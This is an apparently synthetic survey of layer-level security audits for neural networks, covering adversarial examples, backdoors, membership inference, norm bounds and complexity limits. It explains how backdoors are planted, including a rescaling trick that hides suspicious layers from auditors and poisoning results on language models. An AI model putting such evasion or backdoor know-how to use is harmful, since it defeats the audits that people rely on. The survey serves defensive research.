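# Adversarial sensitivity, backdoor signatures and privacy leakage as layer-level security audit signals in neural networks

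## What a layer-level security audit measures and claims

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing it through a series of computing steps called layers. Training sets the numbers inside those layers, which are called weights. Even a small network has too many weights for anyone to find a flaw by reading them one at a time, so a layer-level security audit tries to summarise them. The auditor computes a statistic for each layer of a trained network and treats unusual values as signs of a security weakness.

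A layer-level security audit checks each layer for sensitivity to inputs slightly altered by an attacker, backdoors planted during training, and leakage of information about the training data. If the measurement for one layer stands out, the problem may be in that layer, and an engineer could repair it without changing the rest of the network. But a measurement can stand out for other reasons, so the reliability of the audit's conclusion depends largely on how the auditor infers that an unusual layer is at fault.

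### A small classifier as a chain of layers

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) uses a simple network that reads 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. It outputs ten probabilities, one per digit, and classifies 99.5% of digits correctly. Four of its layers have weights. The first, conv1, slides 16 small filters across the image, and each filter responds to one local pattern. The second, conv2, applies 32 filters to the result. The third, fc1, has 512 units, each connected to all of conv2's output, and the fourth, fc2, has one unit per digit. Between these steps, the network also averages neighbouring values, which involves no weights.

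In symbols, a network with L layers is a composition of functions,

$$f = f_L \circ \cdots \circ f_2 \circ f_1,$$

where $f_1$ acts first. Write $a_0 = x$ for the input. Layer $\ell$ then computes

$$a_\ell = \phi(W_\ell\, a_{\ell-1} + b_\ell).$$

Here $W_\ell$ is the layer's weight matrix, $b_\ell$ is a vector of fixed offsets, and $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The vector $a_\ell$ is the layer's activation. Unlike the weights, the activations change with every image. Because $a_\ell$ depends on the weights of every layer up to and including $\ell$, an odd activation at fc1 may be caused by conv1.

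### Three weaknesses

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gives a wrong output. An attacker might take an image of a 3 that the digit classifier reads correctly and shift many pixels by amounts no person would notice, until the network outputs 8. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), mentions well-known cases in which altered images led vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. Nobody has tampered with the model in these attacks, and Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as something like bugs in honest networks.

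A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has added to a model and that appears only when the input carries a particular pattern, the trigger. Gu and colleagues built one by copying some of the training images, adding a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in ordinary MNIST images, changing the labels of those copies and retraining. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. On clean images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the untampered network's. On images with the bright pixel, the network failed to give the attacker's chosen label at most 0.09% of the time. In another version, where the pixel turns every digit into the next one up, the average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the untampered network, so comparing the two on ordinary test images would not reveal the backdoor.

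Membership inference means using a model to determine whether a given record was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained on the clinical records of people with a certain disease, where learning that a patient's record was in the training set can reveal that the patient has the disease. The paper's attack reached over 70% accuracy on Texas hospital discharge data.

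Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model, flips a coin, and gives the attacker either a record from the training set or a fresh one, and the attacker has to guess which it is. The simplest attack uses the loss, $-\log f(x)_y$, where $f(x)_y$ is the probability the model gives to the true label. Training lowers the loss on training records, so a low loss suggests membership. If the digit classifier gives 0.999 to the right answer for one image and 0.7 for another, the losses are about 0.001 and 0.36, and the attacker guesses that the first image is the member. The guess can be wrong, because some images are easy enough to have a low loss even if they weren't in the training set.

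Vassilev and colleagues classify adversarial examples (which they call "evasion") and backdoor poisoning as separate attacks on a model's integrity, and membership inference as an attack on privacy. These definitions give no reason to expect all three to show up in the same layer or the same statistic.

### Why auditors inspect finished models

The most direct defence against a backdoor would be to check the training data and monitor the training, but often only the developer can do this. In their survey *Backdoor Learning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) sort the situations by what the defender controls. Someone who trains on a downloaded dataset can still clean the data, change the training and alter the model. If a cloud platform does the training, the user can't control the data actually used or the training run, but can examine the resulting model. Someone who adopts a ready-made model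 gets its files at best. If they can access the model only through a web interface, they can only filter its inputs and outputs.

Organisations take models from vendors and open repositories, or adapt existing ones, with little or no knowledge of how they were made, so the model file may be all they can inspect. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme on backdoors, TrojAI, gives this as the reason for concentrating on models after training.

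The urgency of this is debatable. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently being found in the wild, and that running the programme's detectors on models from public repositories uncovered no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. They rightly add that this does not guarantee safety. But it does mean that nearly everything known about backdoors comes from ones that researchers planted themselves. Adversarial examples and privacy leakage occur even in models trained without malicious interference, so developers have reason to look for them in their own models, to which they have far better access than outsiders would.

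### What each statistic requires of the auditor

Some layer statistics come from the weights alone. Reese and colleagues list minimum, maximum, mean and median, various norms, matrix rank, and the singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The largest singular value is the spectral norm. These statistics take little computation, and the auditor doesn't need to run any images through the network. But the auditor needs other models for comparison to tell whether, for example, a spectral norm of 12 in conv2 is high. The usual method is to train a second classifier on the statistics of many reference models already known to be clean or backdoored. If the suspect model was fine-tuned (trained further) from a trusted public model, the auditor can also subtract the original weights and examine what changed. Reese and colleagues found that this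 made detection significantly easier.

Other statistics come from activations on chosen inputs, and the choice of inputs determines what the auditor can learn. Clean images give each layer's normal range. To measure adversarial sensitivity, the auditor also needs an altered version $x'$ of each clean image $x$, and can then compute the distance between $a_\ell(x')$ and $a_\ell(x)$. Access to the weights helps in making the altered images, too. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) notes that an auditor who can see weights, activations and gradients can mount stronger attacks than one who can only send queries.

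Backdoors are harder, because the auditor does not know the trigger. Gu and colleagues could average a layer's activations over triggered images because they had designed the trigger. An auditor with an unknown model has to either reconstruct a candidate trigger first or use only clean images.

To score a membership attack for a privacy audit, an auditor needs records whose membership in the training set is known. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that even white-box access, which covers weights, code and training procedure, typically leaves out the training data. Shokri and colleagues worked around this with "shadow models". They trained imitations of the target on their own data, learned from the imitations how members and non-members differ, and applied what they learned to the target. This approach again relies on reference models, so it raises the question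 of how closely they resemble the model under audit. Casper and colleagues conclude that properly interpreting an audit result requires knowing what access and methods the auditor had.

### Detection, localisation and reliability

Suppose the auditor has a number for every layer, and one of them is strange. An audit report could then make any of these claims:

- Detection: the model, or a particular input, has the weakness.
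- Localisation: the weakness lies in particular layers, so that changing those layers changes the weakness.
- Reliability: somebody can base a decision on the result, such as rejecting a model or releasing it, including for models unlike the ones in the original tests.

Detection can succeed without localisation. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) describes a defence in which the owner plants a "trapdoor", a deliberate weak spot, in a model. Inputs that exploit it produce a known pattern of activations. On a traffic-sign classifier, every layer after the first two gave a detection rate above 96%, with false alarms on 5% of normal inputs. Small random sets of neurons from those layers worked about as well. Because the signal appeared in nearly every layer, detecting it did not show which layer to fix.

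The largest signal can also appear in a layer that the attacker did not change. In a hypothetical version of the digit classifier, one channel of conv1 outputs 1 when the image has the top bar of a 7, and 0 otherwise. Conv2 multiplies that channel by 4, fc1 multiplies the result by 5, and fc2 classifies the image as a 7 if the value is high. An attacker alters only conv1, so that the channel also outputs 1 when the corner pixel is bright. Adding the bright pixel to an image of a 3 then changes the activations by 1 after conv1, by 4 after conv2 and by 20 after fc1. An auditor who ranks layers by the size of this change will wrongly identify fc1 as the altered layer, although the attack did not change its weights. Replacing fc1 with the same layer from a clean copy of the network still leaves the triggered 3 classified as a 7, whereas replacing conv1 removes the backdoor.

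Dividing each difference by the layer's normal response to a real 7 (1, 4 and 20) doesn't fix this, because all three layers then tie. Picking the earliest layer where a difference appears gives the right answer in the toy case, but in a real network any change to the image slightly changes the output of conv1, with or without a backdoor. Deleting the channel at fc1 would also stop the attack, but the network would then misread genuine 7s. A weakness can therefore be suppressed at a layer other than the one where it entered, and a repair has to be judged by its side effects as well as by whether it stops the attack.

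The evidence from real backdoors is similarly mixed. In the digit network, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed to do nothing except recognise the trigger. In a larger traffic-sign network, with a trigger the size of a Post-it note, they found no such filters, but they found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present. They guess that the larger network detects the trigger over several layers. If so, the backdoor may not be in any single layer.

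Up to that point, Gu and colleagues' work was a measurement study, meaning they observed the layers without altering the model. An intervention study replaces, retrains or resets layers and records what happens to the weakness, as with the swaps in the toy example. Gu and colleagues partly did this by multiplying the weights feeding those neurons by 20. In their scenario, a user then retrained the final layers for Swedish road signs. Accuracy on triggered images was 45.1%, compared with 61.6% without the multiplication, and accuracy on clean images fell from 74.9% to 68.3%. The neurons clearly carry the backdoor, but the experiment doesn't show whether changing an earlier layer would have had as much effect.

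A result from a neighbouring field suggests that this gap matters. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied where GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, stores facts. It used causal tracing, which garbles the subject of a sentence so that the model loses the answer, then restores the original activations at a few layers and measures how much of the answer comes back. Over 652 facts, the amount that came back at a layer was a poor guide to how well editing that layer would change the fact. The correlation between tracing and editing success was −0.13 at the layer that the standard editing method uses, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%.

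The edits targeted facts rather than security weaknesses, and most added new information instead of removing old information, so the result does not transfer directly to security audits. But causal tracing intervenes on the activations, which makes it a more rigorous test than reading off a statistic, and its results still did not show where to edit. Hase and colleagues also point out that a change in behaviour after editing the suggested component is weak confirmation, because the same edit might have worked elsewhere. A proper test of localisation must also alter the layers that the statistic did not single out.

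### Measures of attack and detection

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered each one within a fixed limit, such as a maximum change per pixel. It is only as informative as the attack used, since a weak attack makes any model look robust. For backdoors, the corresponding measure is the attack success rate, which Li and colleagues define as the proportion of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target label. They pair it with accuracy on clean inputs, because an attacker wants both to be high. The single-pixel backdoors in the digit classifier had success rates of at least 99.91%.

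Detectors need different measures. A detector typically gives each case a score and raises an alarm when the score is above some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that set off the alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of good cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

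A single number summarising all thresholds can be badly misleading. Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary membership attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first seriously breaches a few people's privacy and the second is useless. Their real example is the loss attack, which averaged 60% accuracy against an image classifier. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. Nearly all its accuracy above chance came from recognising non-members, and at a 0.1% false positive rate it found no members. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. *LeakBoost* (2026), a recent membership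 attack, still follows that convention and treats AUC as a supplement.

The same caution applies to backdoor detectors. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, a detector that catches 90% of them with a 5% false positive rate would produce about 50 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones per thousand models screened. Roughly one alarm in 56 would be real. That detector might have an excellent AUC, but a company that discarded every model it flagged would almost always be discarding good ones. Some false alarms would also be hard to rule out on closer inspection. Reese and colleagues report that ordinary misclassification was a persistent source of false alarms, since a network that consistently gets one category wrong through poor training can look a lot like one with a backdoor.

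## What theory allows a layer statistic to show

Stronger test attacks and more reference models would reduce some errors in a layer-level audit, but other errors follow from mathematical limits that more data would not remove. For adversarial examples, theory gives layer statistics some initial support, because the weights of each layer limit how much a small change to the input can grow by the time it reaches the output.

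### The Lipschitz product bound

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change that it allows. If layer 1 has constant $K_1$ and layer 2 has constant $K_2$, applying the definition twice gives

$$\|f_2(f_1(x')) - f_2(f_1(x))\| \le K_2\,\|f_1(x') - f_1(x)\| \le K_2 K_1\,\|x' - x\|.$$

The same step works for any number of layers, so a network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. Each of those is easy to bound. In $\phi(Wa + b)$, the offset $b$ cancels when one output is subtracted from another, and $W$ stretches the difference by at most its spectral norm $\|W\|_2$. The usual $\phi$, the one that sets negative values to zero, is called ReLU, and it never enlarges a difference. Therefore

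$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le \|W_1\|_2 \, \|W_2\|_2 \cdots \|W_L\|_2.$$

This bound gives auditors a reason to worry about layers with large norms. CGVulnScan, a tool that scores layers for several weaknesses together, uses the bound.

A small product guarantees some adversarial robustness. *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* (2024) defines the adversarial distance of a correctly classified input as the length of the smallest change that gives it a wrong label. Suppose the correct class outscores the runner-up by a margin $m$, and the network has Lipschitz constant at most $K$. A change of length $r$ moves the vector of scores by at most $Kr$, which can close the gap between two scores by at most $\sqrt{2}Kr$. The adversarial distance is therefore at least $m/(\sqrt{2}K)$.

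A large product proves much less, because the true constant may be far below it. Take two layers without offsets, with weight matrices

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ each have spectral norm 2, so the product of their norms is 4. But $W_1$ doubles the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 0.1, while $W_2$ does the reverse, so the composed map multiplies both coordinates by 0.2. Its true Lipschitz constant is therefore 0.2, and adding a ReLU after each layer doesn't change it. With a margin of 4, the product guarantees an adversarial distance of only 0.71, whereas the true constant guarantees 14.1. For five such pairs in a row, the product is 1,024 and the true constant is 0.00032.

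A spectral norm measures how much a matrix stretches inputs in the direction it stretches most, but the previous layer may send almost nothing in that direction. Each layer here looks like an amplifier if the auditor examines it alone, even though the network as a whole doesn't amplify anything.

The way the auditor measures a change also matters, because the norm and the radius are part of any robustness specification (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The spectral norm measures changes by Euclidean length, but many attacks limit the change to each pixel. On a 28-by-28 image, changing every pixel by 0.1 produces a change of Euclidean length 2.8, well outside a guarantee of 0.71. For a single linear score $w \cdot x + b$, the distance to the decision boundary is exactly $|w \cdot x + b|$ divided by the Euclidean length of $w$, or by the sum of the absolute values of its entries if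 the limit is per pixel. A classifier with weights (6, 0) is therefore more sensitive than one with weights (3, 4) by the Euclidean measure (6 to 5), but less sensitive under a per-pixel limit (6 to 7).

### Rescaling can reverse the ranking

There is a more basic problem with comparing layers by norm. Consider the two-layer network

$$f(x) = 3 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(2x).$$

Multiplying the first weight of $3 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ by 10 and dividing the second by 10 gives $0.3 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(20x)$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$, both formulas give the same output for every $x$. An auditor who ranks layers by norm will flag the second layer of the original (3 versus 2) but the first layer of the rescaled copy (20 versus 0.3), even though the same adversarial examples, triggers and output-based membership attacks work on both.

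The trick also works for ReLU networks of any depth, as long as the offsets are rescaled to match. A network whose layers have norms 2, 3 and 5 has an equivalent with norms 30, 1 and 1, and another with 1, 1 and 30. The product stays at 30, but any ranking of the layers is possible. A dishonest supplier could use this to hide an unusual norm or shift suspicion to a different layer, without losing accuracy.

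Norms could still be useful in practice. Developers who follow the same training recipe tend to get layers of similar scale, so an unusual norm might correlate with a weakness among their models. But the auditor would then be relying on that correlation, and has no reason to expect it in models trained differently.

Some normalisations remove the problem. The stable rank of a matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, doesn't change when the whole matrix is multiplied by 10. Nor does the relative change in activation, $\|a_\ell(x') - a_\ell(x)\| / \|a_\ell(x)\|$, because the factor of 10 cancels. But in ReLU networks, each hidden unit can also be rescaled by its own factor, which the next layer divides out. For example, if $W_1$ and $W_2$ are both the 2-by-2 identity matrix, $W_1$ has stable rank 2. Multiplying the weights into one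 hidden unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 lowers the stable rank of $W_1$ to 1.01 without changing the function.

Neither kind of rescaling changes the statistic if each unit's change is divided by that unit's standard deviation over a fixed set of clean images, with units that never vary left out. The result measures how unusual the change in a layer's activations is, not how much the layer contributes to the model's failure.

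To measure contribution, the auditor could multiply each unit's change by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that unit's activation. If $x$ moves from 1 to 1.1 in the original network, the hidden activation changes by 0.2 and the gradient is 3, so the product is 0.6. In the rescaled copy, the activation changes by 2 and the gradient is 0.3, so the product is again 0.6. This measure doesn't depend on scale, but it no longer ranks the layers. When a small change passes through a plain chain of layers, each layer's products add up to the change in the output, so every layer has the same total. The digit classifier with the altered conv1 ended in the same kind of tie.

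A last option is to fix a convention, such as rescaling every hidden unit so that its incoming weights have length 1. The original and its copy then both become $6 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Two auditors would get the same numbers, but the second layer has the larger norm only because the convention moves all the scale into that layer.

### Layers that merge different images

In *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023) avoid the issue of scale by studying how the early layers limit what the later ones can do. They treat the first few layers as a fixed feature extractor $f$ and ask how well any classifier built on $f$ could perform.

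Take two images $u$ and $v$ with different labels, and let an attacker change each by up to some budget. If the attacker can turn $u$ into $\tilde u$ and $v$ into $\tilde v$ so that $f(\tilde u) = f(\tilde v)$, the later layers receive the same vector in both cases. They have to give the same answer, which must be wrong for one of the images. Bhagoji and colleagues define the distance between $u$ and $v$ as the smallest budget that allows such a collision:

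$$\varepsilon^*_f(u, v) = \inf_{\tilde u, \tilde v \,:\, f(\tilde u) = f(\tilde v)} \max\big(d(u, \tilde u),\, d(v, \tilde v)\big).$$

Without an extractor, the closest collision is at the midpoint between $u$ and $v$, so the distance is half of $\|u - v\|$, and adding an extractor can only shorten it.

One of their examples uses a pair of ReLUs as the extractor. Let $u = (1, 4)$ and $v = (9, -5)$. These points are about 12.04 apart, so making them collide in the input space needs a budget of half that, 6.02. With the ReLUs, the attacker can instead move $u$ to $(4, 0)$ and $v$ to $(4, -5)$, each a move of length 5. The ReLUs map both points to $(4, 0)$ because they turn the $-5$ into 0. The extractor therefore reduces the required budget from 6.02 to 5.

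For a linear extractor, the distance is exactly half the length of the part of $v - u$ that the matrix does not send to zero. It does not depend on how strongly the matrix stretches the remaining directions, so multiplying a layer's weights by 10 does not change it. The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(2, 0.1)$ from the earlier example counts as harmless because it sends no nonzero vector to zero.

Bhagoji and colleagues extend the analysis from pairs of images to a whole dataset by drawing a graph with an edge between any two images of opposite classes that can collide within the budget. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, a 2021 paper on classifiers in general, used such a graph for the raw inputs. Under attack, a classifier's probabilities of being right on two connected images can add up to at most 1. No classifier using the extractor can achieve a loss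 below the lowest one that satisfies all these limits. Collisions after a ReLU layer are difficult to find, and the search algorithm may miss some, but a missed collision only lowers the bound.

They tested small networks on two-class problems from MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. In a fully connected network with hidden layers of 300 and 200 units, the bound on the loss of robustness rose at the first linear layer and rose significantly again at the first ReLU. The second linear layer added little, which they attributed to this particular architecture. Narrower versions of the network were less robust. In a convolutional network, the first linear convolution caused no loss of robustness because it outputs many more numbers than it takes in.

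The norms could not provide this kind of localisation. If two images produce the same output at the first ReLU, no change to the later layers can separate them. But the bound describes the best possible classifier on top of those features, and the network's actual later layers may perform much worse.

The method also has a limitation, which Wang and Cullina (2026) set out to fix in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*. If an extractor is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, two changed images collide only if they are identical, and the distance goes back to half of $\|u - v\|$. Every injective extractor therefore counts as perfectly robust, however badly it arranges the features, because a later layer could in principle undo the damage. The method attributes all loss of robustness to layers that reduce dimension. The intermediate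 layers of convolutional networks usually have far more dimensions than the input, so the method gives no information about their individual contributions.

In the ReLU example, a small change to the activation function restores the original distance. Replacing each ReLU with a "leaky" version, which multiplies negative values by 0.001 instead of setting them to zero, turns the $-5$ into $-0.005$ and changes hardly anything else. But the leaky version is injective, so the distance rises from 5 back to 6.02.

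Wang and Cullina's solution is to apply a random linear projection to the extractor's output, reducing its dimension, and then measure the distance. *Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters* (2023) explains that a random projection approximately preserves the distance between any two points, which makes it a reasonable kind of compression. The projection should mostly keep well-separated features apart, but features that the extractor places close together become easy to merge.

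Suppose an extractor keeps the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 0.001, and take $u = (0, 0)$ and $v = (0, 2)$. The original distance is 1, the same as with no extractor. If we then project by adding the two features together, the attacker needs a budget of only about 0.001 to cause a collision, compared with 0.71 for the same projection without the squeezing. Wang and Cullina report that, for extractors with high-dimensional outputs, their extension gives non-trivial information about how well the features would support a robust classifier.

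A drawback of the extension is that a plain random projection responds to feature rescaling that needn't change the network's function. If one feature is scaled by 0.001, for example, the next layer of a ReLU network can reverse the change. An auditor would therefore have to standardise each feature first. I don't think any choice of measure avoids this problem. If the measure ignores every change a later layer could undo, all injective layers score the same. Otherwise, the score depends partly on how the network happens to encode its features.

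Other work supports the suspicion that layers that compress features make a network less robust. *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility in Neural Networks* (Gao et al., 2026) proves that a network's robustness can be as low as $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the best possible, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, or 1/28 for a 28-by-28 image. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers* (2025) reports that enlarging the input images or slightly changing how the network downsamples improves both accuracy and robustness. Neither result gives an auditor a number that identifies the weak layer in a finished model.

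*A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness* (2023) comes closer to linking the robustness of part of a network to that of the whole. It proves that if one part is robust in a defined sense, and each later layer depends on that part strongly enough, then the remaining layers are robust too. Because of the second condition, an auditor has to measure how strongly the later layers depend on the early ones, as well as how robust the early layers are.

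### Undetectable backdoors

The best-known theorem about backdoors is negative. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. The company returns a model and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can make the model give a different answer by slightly changing an input.

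They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the company's model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. If $h$ is an honest model, $\tilde h$ a backdoored one, and $T$ any efficient test that outputs 1 to raise an alarm, then

$$\big|\Pr[T(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[T(h) = 1]\big|$$

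must be negligible. In other words, the true positive rate and the false positive rate are practically equal, so every efficient detector has an AUC of about 0.5.

The theorem has two forms, which differ in what the tester can see. In the black-box form, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. This form applies to any model and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. Even a tester who can query both the original and the backdoored model cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ without the key. This form does not limit what an auditor might find by inspecting weights.

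The white-box form is the relevant one for layer statistics. In it, the tester gets the complete model, including every weight, and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability for two kinds of model. The proof for Random Fourier Features, a method that passes the data through randomly chosen waves before fitting a simple classifier, assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard. The proof for a ReLU network with a single hidden layer assumes that it is hard to find a densely connected group hidden in a random graph. Cryptographers widely rely on assumptions like the first, but no one has proven either.

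Any layer statistic that an auditor can compute efficiently is a test of this kind, and so is a classifier trained on a thousand such statistics. Spectral norms, stable ranks and activation distances therefore all fail on these models. Goldwasser and colleagues say this explicitly about spectral detection methods.

If a robust training method admits an undetectable backdoor, someone can produce a model that no efficient test can distinguish from an honestly trained robust one, even though every input has an adversarial example. A certificate that is quick to compute and never wrongly declares a model robust, such as the Lipschitz product bound, cannot certify the backdoored model at the radius of the backdoor. Because the certificate is itself an efficient test, it must almost always fail to certify the honestly trained model at that radius too.

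So a clean audit cannot prove that a model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor. Audits can still be useful, because the theorem is limited. Its white-box form covers two simple families of models, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods. It also concerns an attacker who goes to great lengths to hide the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by poisoning the training data would probably not meet the white-box standard, because spectral defences can expose them.

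*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit on attacks in which the rule that decides which inputs are triggers enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. For such an attack to work, the training procedure must learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to recover it. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be planted this way. Kaneko tested two rules, each dependent on a secret, on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the text, and both stayed at chance when recovering the secret meant solving a hard lattice problem.

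This result is of limited help to an auditor because the defender needs examples already labelled as triggered or not, and an auditor with an unfamiliar model has none. Kaneko's theorem is also about reconstructing the rule, and he states that detecting whether a backdoor exists is a separate problem.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss defences that don't require detecting the backdoor. The customer could verify the training computation, provided the company doesn't choose the random numbers. Adding random noise to inputs can also neutralise a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. A few more rounds of training may not help, since their signature-based backdoors can survive further training.

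### The computing cost of an exact answer

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, asks how much computation it takes to answer a security question exactly in the worst case, whether or not anyone has tried to hide anything. Certifying robustness for a ReLU network is in the complexity class co-NP, because a single adversarial example refutes a claim of robustness and can be checked quickly. But no known method always finds such an example, or rules one out, in polynomial time.

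Finding a backdoor is harder. Wurm's version of the question gives the auditor a fixed patch of the image, a finite set of allowed pixel values and a target class $j$. The auditor must decide whether

$$\exists\, \tau \;\; \forall x : \quad N(x \text{ with patch } \tau) = j,$$

that is, whether some pattern $\tau$ sends every input in a given region to the target class. Even if an informant supplied the right pattern, confirming that it works on every input could be as hard as certifying robustness. Wurm proves that the problem is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, the class one level above. No method can solve it with a polynomial number of robustness checks unless the levels of this hierarchy collapse into each other, which most complexity theorists doubt.

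Unless P = NP, a layer statistic computed in polynomial time must therefore give the wrong answer for some networks. This is a worst-case result, so those networks may not resemble any that people train. The definition is also strict, because a trigger that failed on one image in the region would not count. Wurm notes that his result and the one by Goldwasser and colleagues do not imply each other, because they rule out efficient detection for particular planted backdoors, while he classifies the difficulty of the general problem.

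Wurm also offers a possible explanation for some false alarms. Many detectors try to reconstruct a trigger by adjusting pixel values smoothly, as if any value were allowed. In his counterexample, the only allowed values are 0 and 1, and neither works as a trigger. A value of 0.5 does, because it activates neither a feature nor its opposite, so the smooth search reports a backdoor in a clean network.

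On privacy, Wurm shows that it is co-NP-complete to decide whether outputs in a given range determine the input to within a set distance. This result concerns the inputs users send to a model, so it doesn't settle how hard it is to detect leakage of training data. Deciding whether some small change to the stored weights can make a network produce an unsafe output is complete for $\exists\mathbb{R}$, a class that covers systems of polynomial equations over the real numbers. This holds even for networks with no non-linear steps, and tightening the limit on the size of the changes doesn't make the problem easier. The proof requires some weights to be used in more than one place, as in every convolutional layer.

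## Measuring how adversarial inputs change each layer's activations

Computing exact answers to security questions can take too long, so an auditor may instead attack the network and compare each layer's activations on the clean and altered inputs. This measures how much a layer's activations change, but not how much the layer contributes to the network's failure.

### The Layer Vulnerability Score

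Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, apply this comparison to a small classifier that labels network connections as normal traffic or attacks. It reads 42 features of each connection and has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units. For layer $\ell$ and a batch of $B$ inputs, their Layer Vulnerability Score is

$$\mathrm{LVS}_\ell = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{\|a_\ell(x_i') - a_\ell(x_i)\|_2}{\|a_\ell(x_i)\|_2 + 10^{-8}},$$

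where the tiny constant prevents division by zero. A score of 0.1 means that the attack moved the layer's activation by a tenth of its normal length, on average. Like any relative change in activation, the score still depends on how individual units are scaled.

The algorithm runs a clean batch through the network and stores the activations of every hidden layer. It then does the same with the adversarial versions, computes each layer's score, and raises an alarm if any layer's score is above that layer's threshold:

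$$\tau_\ell = \max\{\mu_\ell + 2.5\,\sigma_\ell,\; 1.2\,m_\ell\}.$$

Here $\mu_\ell$, $\sigma_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the mean, standard deviation and maximum of the scores on clean validation data. If they are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.06, the two candidate thresholds are 0.045 and 0.072, and the detector uses the larger. A single unusual clean record can therefore determine how large a change the detector ignores.

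The bigger problem is that every score needs a pair of inputs. An auditor has both because they make the adversarial copies themselves. A deployed detector receives only one input, and if an attacker has altered it, the defender has no original to compare it with. It's also unclear what the clean validation records should be compared with. If each is compared with itself, every score is 0 and so is the threshold. Nasir and colleagues report no true or false positive rates for the threshold, so there is no evidence that it works as a detector.

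They do report how well their training method, LARAR, resists attacks. It adds the layer scores, among other terms, to adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples as well as clean ones. The data come from UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network traffic, with 65,865 records for training and 16,467 for testing. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every feature once, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and stays within a fixed limit. A transfer attack reuses adversarial examples made against a different model. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

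| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.23 | 12.47 | 8.92 | 15.34 |
| Adversarial | 94.88 | 27.00 | 28.70 | 38.29 |
| LARAR | 95.01 | 31.45 | 33.18 | 42.51 |

LARAR is about four percentage points more accurate than ordinary adversarial training under each attack, but with only two classes, 33% is still below the 50% expected from random guessing. PGD is normally the stronger attack, yet both defended models are more accurate under PGD than under FGSM. The settings may explain this, because PGD's ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature at most 0.1 from its random starting point, although the limit allows changes of 0.3. A better-tuned PGD attack would probably give lower accuracies.

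The scores don't rank the two layers consistently. At the start of training, layer 1 scored 0.1562 and layer 2 scored 0.1715. By the twentieth and last epoch (pass through the training data), the order had reversed, with scores of 0.1247 and 0.1140. The training algorithm also raises the attack limit from 0.015 to 0.3 over those epochs. If the scores come from the training batches, the first and last ones were measured under attacks with different limits.

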